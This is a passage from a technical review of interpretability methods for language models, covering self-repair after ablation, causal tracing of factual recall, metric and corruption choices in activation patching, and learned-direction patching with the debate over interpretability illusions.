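A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 removes any difference in that value between the two prompts, and −1 replaces it with the value from the other prompt.

Zero ablation always sets *v* to 0, but the resulting dose depends on the pair. If the paired values are 4 and 0, the midpoint is 2 and the dose is 2(0 − 2)/4 = −1, a full swap. If they are 5 and 3, the midpoint is 4 and the dose is 2(0 − 4)/2 = −4, far outside the range from −1 to +1 spanned by the two prompts. On the partner prompt of the first pair, the neuron is already at 0, so the dose is +1 and zeroing it changes nothing. Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, its average dose is close to 0, but for name-mover 9.6 the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

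To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, the researchers replaced its activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core neurons had received the same dose relative to that prompt's own values. The contribution *E* is the resulting fall in the margin for the right verdict. The proposed law is

*E(λ) = own + γλ*

A unit with a negative slope γ contributes more as the signal weakens, and the paper calls it a counterweight. A unit with a positive slope is a relay. These are the fitted lines for three neurons in Mistral-7B:

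| Neuron (layer, number) | own | γ | Dose +1 (intact) | Dose 0 | Dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 8773 | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| 24, 4907 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 24, 5072 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The neuron in layer 31 opposes the correct answer, but less as the signal weakens. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 contributes nothing in the intact model and more with each step away from it, as a backup component appears to do in a deletion experiment. Both neurons' contributions change roughly along a straight line, with no sudden jump. So a neuron can act as a counterweight without opposing the answer in the intact model.

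Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different among other units.

The test supports a straight line less decisively than the word "law" suggests. After fitting the lines at doses +1, 0 and −1, the researchers measured the responses at +½ and −½, and the lines' predictions were off by a median of 9% of each unit's range. Joining the neighbouring measured points or fitting a quadratic curve predicted the new responses better. The response is smooth and close to linear within this range, and levels off beyond a full swap.

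The researchers then varied two name-movers in GPT-2 small, 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads of the name-completion circuit are in later layers, so they can respond. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those are labelled backups. Head 10.7, which suppresses the name the model is about to output, had the steepest slope (−0.89, against −0.13 for the next). Of the three heads that did not follow the law, two barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers varied 10.7 along with the name-movers.

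They also checked whether rescaling could explain their results. In three neurons from three models, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because the interventions differ. Deletion usually shortens the stream, but swapping a signal for its opposite need not, so the paper does not apply the 4.5% limit to deletion.

The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at one token, and from ten heads in GPT-2. The paper does not rule out that some components have no connection to the signal in the intact model and become active only after a deletion.

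### How much of the repair is release

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair into parts that add up to the total. They used the name-completion task and removed the heads that retrieve the right name. The direct contribution of those heads gives an expected loss, and the difference between it and the observed loss is the repair:

*expected loss − observed loss = release + change in other components + rescaling*

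Release is the repair that comes from answer-suppressing heads suppressing the answer less. In GPT-2 XL with ten retrieval heads removed, total repair was 0.97 logits. Release supplied 0.32 of this and other components supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. The suppressing heads lowered the margin by only 0.41 in the intact model, so release could have supplied little more. With twenty or more heads removed, the other components supplied at least twice as much as release.

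This doesn't refute the counterweight account, since "other components" covers every head and MLP layer outside the removed and suppressing sets, which would include all three neurons in the table above. Given the 0.51, a few answer-suppressing heads cannot explain most of the repair, but we can't tell from that figure whether the other components switched on or followed a fixed slope.

A second experiment, on Pythia models, is more relevant to the dispute. Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads while every other component still received it. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as they had under full removal, but the backup heads' contribution barely changed or fell slightly. The suppressing heads thus seem to respond directly to the retrieval heads, and the backup heads to changes elsewhere in the network. A counterweight could still respond through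 intermediate components. In GPT-2 small, however, the measured slopes correlated at 0.82 with how strongly each head's weights read the name-movers' output, which suggests a direct link. The two results are hard to reconcile because one covers ten heads in one model and the other comes from a different intervention in another model.

Repair also varied with model size. For an expected loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B recovered only about 0.12. Backup heads still contributed to repair in Pythia-12B. In a separate test with an expected loss of 0.85 logits, the observed loss was 0.58. It rose to 0.88 when the researchers held the backup heads at their original outputs, and to 1.02 when they also held the suppressing heads.

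### What a graded intervention can settle

If a backup switches on when a signal fails, its contribution should stay flat as the signal is gradually weakened, then rise once the signal drops below some level. If the response is a fixed coupling, the contribution should change in proportion to the reduction in the signal, starting from the first small reduction. For the units that follow the law, the dose measurements fit the second pattern better.

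But a straight line does not rule out a backup. In the three-site network worked by hand earlier, B supplies whatever A fails to. Lowering A from 3 to 1.5 to 0 makes B write 0, then 1.5, then 3, a straight line with an own term of 1.5 and a slope of −1.5. B would count as a counterweight under the law, but it is also a backup by any ordinary definition. The graded results are therefore evidence against components that switch on at a threshold, but not against components that replace a missing signal in proportion to the loss.

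The decomposition by Gupta and colleagues implies instead that release should stop growing once the suppressing heads no longer suppress anything, while the contribution from other components can keep rising. In Pythia-410M, removing retrieval heads one at a time had eliminated nearly all the suppression by the tenth head, while the net contribution from the other components grew.

### Why repair exists

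Self-repair seems to waste capacity, because a trained model never loses a head in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that tolerate such damage. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some self-repair, apparently including rescaling, is a side effect of pushing the network into states it never normally reaches.

They also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which says that each layer receives a draft of the answer and tends to reduce its remaining error. If an early head fails, a later head can then correct the error. In support, they found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if the task were already done. GPT-2's backup heads also started copying names when they received the input that the name-movers normally read. As evidence against the hypothesis, induction heads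 do not seem to be repaired, and some circuits need several specialised steps that later layers can't easily repeat.

Gupta and colleagues propose that the middle layers of smaller models favour the right name too strongly, and that suppressing heads develop to correct this. The overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which is consistent with the proposal but does not show that one caused the other.

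Networks can tolerate damaged inputs without having been trained on any. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers on clean arithmetic sequences and found that the models often continued a sequence correctly after some of its numbers had been corrupted. Garg and Beck treat this as related to, but distinct from, repair after ablation. A corrupted input leaves all the network's components working, so the result does not explain why backup heads exist.

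### Reading a small ablation effect

A component with a large direct effect but a small ablation effect may have a canceller or a backup, as in the hand-worked network. If later components were cancelling it, as N does with P, the small effect correctly measures how much it raised the answer's score in the intact network. If a backup took over after the ablation, the intact network did rely on the component, despite the small effect. Looking at the later components in the intact run helps distinguish the two cases, because a canceller lowers the answer's score there, while a silent backup contributes nothing. Holding later components at their original outputs does not help, because the score then falls by the full direct effect in both cases.

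The intervention may also have been small. If a suspected planning channel is already near zero in most of the tested positions, zeroing it will have little effect there, whatever its role. Copying in the channel's value from a paired situation that calls for a different plan avoids this problem because it changes the channel by a known amount, −1.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that self-repair will interfere with finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when repair hides part of their effect, and only borderline components are likely to be misclassified. This argument is weaker when repair is nearly complete, as it was in Pythia-410M. It also doesn't apply to comparisons between models, because the same 0.5-logit loss did not reduce the small Pythia model's answer margin but reduced the large one's by about 0.38.

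## How corruption, window and metric change the map of factual recall

The settings of a patching experiment affect where the largest effect appears, so researchers can be misled about the location even when no backup component interferes. The best-studied case is the search for where GPT models store facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, carried out this search with a method they called causal tracing. They took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They ran each prompt in three ways:

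1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they added random Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens on entry to the network. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves.
3. In the restoration run, they added the noise again but put back the clean state at one token and one layer, then let the rest of the network run.

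The effect of a site is the rise in probability that restoring it produces:

*indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and the site restored) − P(answer, with noise)*

Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt recovered much of the loss, as expected so close to the output. More surprisingly, restoring middle layers at the last token of the subject also raised the probability. Restoring the whole state there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss.

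To find which part of the layer was responsible, the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at once. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP windows and 1.6 for attention windows. In a further test, they restored a state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the low-layer states depend on the MLPs in between for their effect.

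Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject and that attention later carries the results to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Swapping the subject instead of adding noise

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the corruption, the metric and the window. They replaced the subject with another real one, such as the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple, instead of adding noise. They built 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens and restored five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL.

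Noise corruption produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps across window sizes.

They suggest this is because noise of this kind never occurs in training, so it may disrupt the model's normal workings as well as remove the fact. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, where they corrupted the second "John". On clean prompts, the name-mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, the heads attended to the other name in the same way. After noise, the heads divided their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), which they do not do on normal prompts. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered all of the lost logit difference after a swap but only 49%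 after noise, so noise made these heads look less important than they are.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and noise does not always produce the sharper peak. In arithmetic problems given to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as those from adding noise. Meng and colleagues had checked that their map held under other kinds of noise, but they did not try replacing the subject with another real one.

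Swapping also requires choosing what to change in the input. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name-movers in every setting. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three in five of six settings but none of the S-inhibition heads. Both maps can be right, since each corruption changes different information. The choice is harder when an input has no obvious counterpart, so researchers studying a chess network used a weaker chess model to pick the altered positions.

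### Probability and logit difference

The choice of metric can change which tokens appear to matter most. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers at every subject token, added up the effects across layers, and compared the last subject token with the middle ones. With swaps, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token mattered more than the middle tokens in probability but less in logit difference.

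Heimersheim and Nanda explain that most patching effects add up in logits, and that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold. Suppose only two answers are possible, and corruption leaves the right one 7.5 logits behind. Five layers each add 3 logits in its favour when they work normally. Restoring the residual stream after one of these layers brings back what that layer and the earlier ones wrote, but later layers still work from corrupted tokens. If *d* is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^−*d*).

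| Stream restored after | Logit difference | Gain in logits | Probability | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −7.5 | – | 0% | – |
| layer 1 | −4.5 | 3 | 1% | 1 |
| layer 2 | −1.5 | 3 | 18% | 17 |
| layer 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 82% | 64 |
| layer 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 99% | 17 |
| layer 5 | 7.5 | 3 | 100% | 1 |

All five layers contribute equally, but a plot of the gains in probability has one sharp peak at layer 3. The strength of the corruption determines where the peak falls. If a weaker corruption left the right answer only 4.5 logits behind, each layer would restore 2.4 logits and the peak would move to layer 2 in the same network.

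This could partly explain why noise gives higher peaks. In the name-completion task, the right name kept a probability of 0.13 after noise but only 0.03 after a swap, so the same gain in logits raised the probability more after noise. It cannot be the whole reason, because in factual recall the noise peak was also higher when measured in logit difference.

Using probability as the metric can also obscure components that work against the right answer. After a swap had reduced the right name's probability to 3%, no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points, and Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected only if patching it lowered the probability by at least about 2.7 points. Patching head 11.10, which suppresses the right name, lowered it by 2.2 points, so they missed this head with probability but detected it with logit difference.

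Logit difference can make damage look like recovery. After a swap, the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model can reduce that answer's lead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

### Windows of layers

A window involves no training, unlike a learned patch, where researchers train the direction to have a large effect. But a window can still make a location look sharper than it is. It also makes the claim less precise, because the peak that Meng and colleagues reported at layer 17 represents layers 13 to 22.

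To see what restoring several layers together adds, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP layer by itself and summed the effects across each window. If the layers acted independently and the metric were linear, this sum would equal the effect of restoring them together. With noise corruption and probability as the metric, restoring them together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak near layer 15.

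Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the surplus. A window stops corrupted information from passing between the restored layers, and several layers may together perform a computation that none can complete alone. Measuring the effect in probability can also create a surplus, even when the layers don't interact. In the example above, restoring the outputs of the first three layers separately gains about 1 point each, but restoring them together gains 82. Across metrics and corruptions, however, the window's peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum, so the choice of metric is probably not the only cause.

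A single layer can raise the same problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks called experts. Restoring the layer's output restores all the selected experts together. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) measured the experts' effects separately in two models, using noise and logit difference. Restoring the layer worked in both models, but much of the effect came from one identifiable expert only in Qwen3-30B. That model selects eight of 128 experts per token, and one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the layer's effect and did more than the other active experts. Mixtral selects two of eight, and the expert that looked most promising on one set of facts did less than the other active expert on new facts. The selected experts stood out only as a pair,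 which did better than other pairs.

### Restoring and breaking redundant layers

Causal tracing only restores clean activations in a corrupted run. Restoring one layer at a time can find redundant layers, any one of which is enough, but it misses layers that the model needs jointly. Corrupting one layer at a time in a clean run can find the jointly needed layers but misses the redundant ones.

When a set of components restores the behaviour, Heimersheim and Nanda call it a cross-section of the circuit, meaning that all the necessary information passes through it. A circuit can have many cross-sections, so finding one does not rule out others.

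Restoring or corrupting a window of layers can give different results from testing one layer at a time. If the answer requires two layers jointly, a window that restores both can produce a peak that no single layer would. Corrupting two redundant layers together removes the answer's only sources, so it can reveal a dependence that single-layer corruptions miss.

Because of redundancy, the layer a researcher names is also partly arbitrary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that the smallest set of connections that preserves a behaviour needs only one connection from each redundant group. Two researchers could therefore name different layers and both pass the usual faithfulness test. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also recommends combining the two directions.

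### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing facts in the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats an MLP layer's output matrix *W* as a memory that turns a key *k*, the activation pattern for a subject, into a value that encodes facts about it. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, they searched for a value *v* that produces this answer, then changed the matrix to

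*W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)*

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* describes how keys typically vary, and including it limits the disturbance to other stored facts. Averaged over many facts, edits generalized best to new wordings when made at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to the tracing peak. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

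In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J and edited each fact at nine layers. If a model is easiest to edit where it stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, the standard choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

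One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success, such as performance on paraphrases. The link was strongest when they edited the model to give the right answer on a noised input, a task that closely matches causal tracing, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

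In their interpretation, causal tracing and editing measure different things. Causal tracing measures where the network carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt. Editing measures where a change can override that information, which may be possible at many layers because each one adds to the same residual stream. On this view, their result doesn't refute the traced location, but a successful edit no longer counts as evidence for it. The conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact already implied this, because it predicts that edits will work in layers that don't hold the original.

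Park and Jo (2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*) reproduced the traced site in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. All four showed a peak in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. The peak was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts predicted with equal confidence. For facts with a probability of at least 90%, restoration recovered 86% of the loss in Llama and 49% in LLaDA.

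Park and Jo kept the noise, the probability metric and the ten-layer windows, so Zhang and Nanda's objections still apply to these maps. A second experiment provides more independent evidence. In the two diffusion models, they zeroed the MLP outputs at the last subject token, ten layers at a time, without adding noise. The damage varied across layers in nearly the same way as the tracing effect, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. Zeroing and tracing therefore identified the same region, though only to within a ten-layer window.

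Tracing was a less reliable guide to editing. In LLaDA, the average tracing effect had a correlation of 0.98 with editing success across layers. In Dream, the two diverged after the early-to-middle layers. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit in each model by trying them out.

For individual facts, the wording of the prompt can change which layer the trace identifies. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings they used. These are only a few prompts from a software demonstration, but if each trace showed where the model stores the fact, the layer should not change with the phrasing.

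## Learned directions that have more effect than the whole state

Causal tracing copies everything that a layer holds at a token. Many researchers expect a concept such as a goal to take up much less than that, perhaps a single direction in activation space, spread over neurons that also serve other concepts. Subspace patching therefore copies only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. Write *h* for the activation in the current run, *h′* for the activation on another input, and *v* for a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

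*h + ((h′ − h)·v) v*

Everything at right angles to *v* keeps its old value.

Researchers rarely know the right direction in advance, so they train it. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It starts from a guess about the algorithm that the network runs, with at least one intermediate variable. For an agent, the variable might be which of two exits it is heading for. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and repeats four steps:

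1. Take two inputs on which the variable differs.
2. Work out what the algorithm would output on the first input if the variable had its value from the second.
3. Patch the network along the current direction and compare its output with that answer.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to make that answer more probable.

The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new input pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of the method that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

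A perfect score does not establish what the patched activations represent. The original DAS paper reports a perfect alignment with a variable for whether one word entails another, but the representation turned out to consist of smaller representations of the two words' identities. The training also rewards any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the network uses it.

### A route that the network never uses

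Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

*h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = h₃ + 2h₂*

The unit *h₁* has no effect on the output. The unit *h₂* could change the output, but it is 0 on every input, so it is called dormant. The whole signal passes through *h₃*.

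Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the current state, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is now 1 + 2·2 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although *h₃* is still 1.

Variation in a unit that nothing downstream uses (*h₁*) becomes a change in a unit that never varies naturally (*h₂*), as with the diagonal patch in the earlier hand-worked network.

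Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. The layer 8 MLP lies between the name-mover heads and the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, but it contributes little to the task. The researchers trained one direction for name position in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names and templates.

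Their checks for whether a direction relied on a dormant route included patching the entire layer and removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. No part of the residual stream is ignored by all later heads, so there they removed the part of the direction that the three name-mover heads ignore. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A value above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

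| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Ignored part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The trained direction in the MLP has a component that cannot affect the output by itself, yet removing this component eliminates most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The activations also distinguish the two name orders much better along this component than along the rest of the direction, as the dormant-route explanation predicts. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in the same test. Its cosine similarity to the direction to which the name-movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

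Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect does not require anything the layer learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. They recommend training directions in the residual stream instead, since all information at a token has to pass through it.

Dormant routes may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little evidence of those facts. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with an intervention along one direction. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the output of later weights, the intervention's success score fell below 0.001 out of 1. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant route in a layer that does not store the fact.

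### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that don't affect the output of later weights, so even a good direction will include some of that variation.

To show this, they applied the removal check to *h₃*, the unit that carries the signal. The output depends on the hidden state only along (0, 2, 1), so removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the original effect, so the check makes the correct direction look illusory.

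The 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, would strengthen their case, but the patching formula then moves the output all the way to 5. The remainder of (1, 1, 0) points the same way, so it also gives 5 after rescaling. So the check cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output number, though it can be more informative for an MLP that outputs 768 numbers.

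Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The trained MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the prediction. For example, it halves if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, but that name is still the more likely one. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% shift matters because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three such shifts together would reverse it.

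Makelov and colleagues' evidence also included directions that changed one fact into another in GPT-2 XL, each trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for other facts, and that it fits an empty hypothesis, "return the other prompt's answer".

The two groups agree about where GPT-2 carries name position. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Their reply is persuasive about the label and about training on one pair, but a researcher who had seen only the 46.7% result could still have named the wrong component.

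### When the rest of the state pulls back

In both columns of the table, the trained direction has more effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let *Δ* be the difference between the two runs' states at a site, and let *w* be the gradient, which gives the change in output per unit of change in each activation. To first order, meaning that the output responds in a straight line, the effects are

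*whole state: w·Δ*

*direction d of length 1: (w·d)(d·Δ)*

If we split the state into orthogonal directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

If *w* = (3, −1) and *Δ* = (1, 1), patching the first coordinate changes the output by 3·1 = 3, patching the second changes it by −1·1 = −1, and patching both changes it by 2. On these inputs the network always changes both coordinates together, so these results don't show that the first coordinate is the concept and the second is interference. Patching only the first moves the state by (1, 0), which is half of the natural change, (0.5, 0.5), plus a perpendicular move of (0.5, −0.5). The natural half contributes 1 to the output and the perpendicular move contributes 2.

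The first coordinate is not even the best direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the largest first-order effect for one pair is

*½ (w·Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)*

which is about 3.24 here. The direction that achieves it lies halfway between *w* and *Δ*. If *w* and *Δ* are at right angles, the whole state has no effect, but this direction still has an effect of ½‖*w*‖‖*Δ*‖. That is the form of the dormant-route case. Comparing sizes will not always expose a dormant route, though. In the three-unit network, patching (1, 1, 0) and patching the whole state both give exactly 5.

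### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the excess comes from the network or from the training. They began at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input, which they call the total effect. Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, they trained DAS directions with the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the target answer rises. The trained direction exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect.

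They then started from the same initial directions but used a squared-error loss that targets the total effect. The resulting directions had effects that differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. The network limits how large an effect a direction can have, and the objective determines how much of that possible effect the direction produces. In tasks with two possible answers, *w* and the average *Δ* were typically about 80 degrees apart, which allows a direction to have a little over three times the effect of the whole state.

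A second feature might also have caused the excess by opposing the change in output. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, has prompt pairs that change both a noun's identity and its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number and found about the same excess, so the change of noun did not explain it.

Inside the network, the effect of copying the whole state is no longer known in advance and has to be measured. Of 18,221 sites measured in six small models, the cross-entropy direction had significantly more effect than copying the whole state at 16,489. When the squared-error loss used each site's own whole-state effect as its target, the trained direction's effect ended close to that target. When the target was the total effect of the input, the direction still had more effect than the whole state, because most single sites carry only part of the total.

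A direction can have more effect than the whole state even if it wasn't trained. Outside the name-completion task, the difference between the average activations of two classes had 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole state, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. Training with a loss that rewards larger effects favors directions like this one.

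### Effects where the whole state has none

At 4,300 of the sites, copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, but copying only the trained direction did. A whole-state patch at one site can fail because another site still holds the original information, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each site together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer and measured how much the site added. They used whichever result was larger on the training pairs, so a single backup elsewhere in the layer is unlikely to explain these cases. The trained direction's effect at these sites was mostly small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but at one in ten sites it was above 43%.

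Much of this effect arises because a patch can make later attention heads attend strongly to a site that would otherwise get little attention. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their original values, which removed 75% of the summed learned effect at the 4,300 sites. The table shows four sites in Qwen2.5-0.5B for a film review containing "sweet" and "cherished", with each effect given as a multiple of the total effect.

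| Site | Trained direction | Whole state | Trained direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

A map of only the learned directions' effects would make "cherished" at layer 10 look more important than "sweet" at layer 8, but the order is reversed for the whole-state effects.

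On CausalGym, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as the benchmark's whole-state patching baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps and found that nearly all of this lead came from DAS having a larger effect than the whole state at the same sites, so the lead does not show that DAS found better locations. They also found that the released code mistakenly swapped two token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, DAS still beat whole-state patching on all 19.

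Other published results held up better. One path inferred from the benchmark's map also appeared in the whole-state effects. An earlier sentiment direction had a published score of 109.8%, at a site where the whole state gives exactly 100%. A rerun gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so that direction may have no more effect than the whole state.

They propose a check for any learned effect:

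1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, alone and together with another region, and give an interval.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and attribute any excess to the direction that the objective selected.
3. If the whole state has no positive effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend freezing attention in every case. The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, but it only measures the size of an effect and cannot show whether a direction represents the right variable. For example, the residual-stream direction for name position also has more effect than the whole state, but Makelov and colleagues have good independent evidence for it.

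### Activations that never occur naturally

The sideways move in the two-coordinate example may put the network in a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that several common methods produce such states, including some that do not train a direction for its effect. Even copying a single coordinate from one natural state to another can do this. If natural states fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

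A departure is harmless to many claims if later computation ignores it, but "pernicious", in the paper's terms, if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of the paper's small networks, any of three units can push the output towards class A. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changes the answer to A, but the only one of these units that is active is one that is inactive on all natural inputs of either class. The intervention therefore produces the right answer without showing how the network normally recognises class A. An intervention can also look safe in one context and change the behaviour in another.

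Grant and colleagues reduced these departures by adding a second training objective, which pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. But the objective penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and the researchers had no general way to tell them apart.

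In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off after a successful intervention shows whether the success depended on them. Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign of that dependence. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successes that relied on a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones (AUC 0.21 to 0.46 for two distance measures, where guessing gives 0.5).

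In a better test, Liu and Chen clamped each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their ranges. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was unnatural. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some models but not all.

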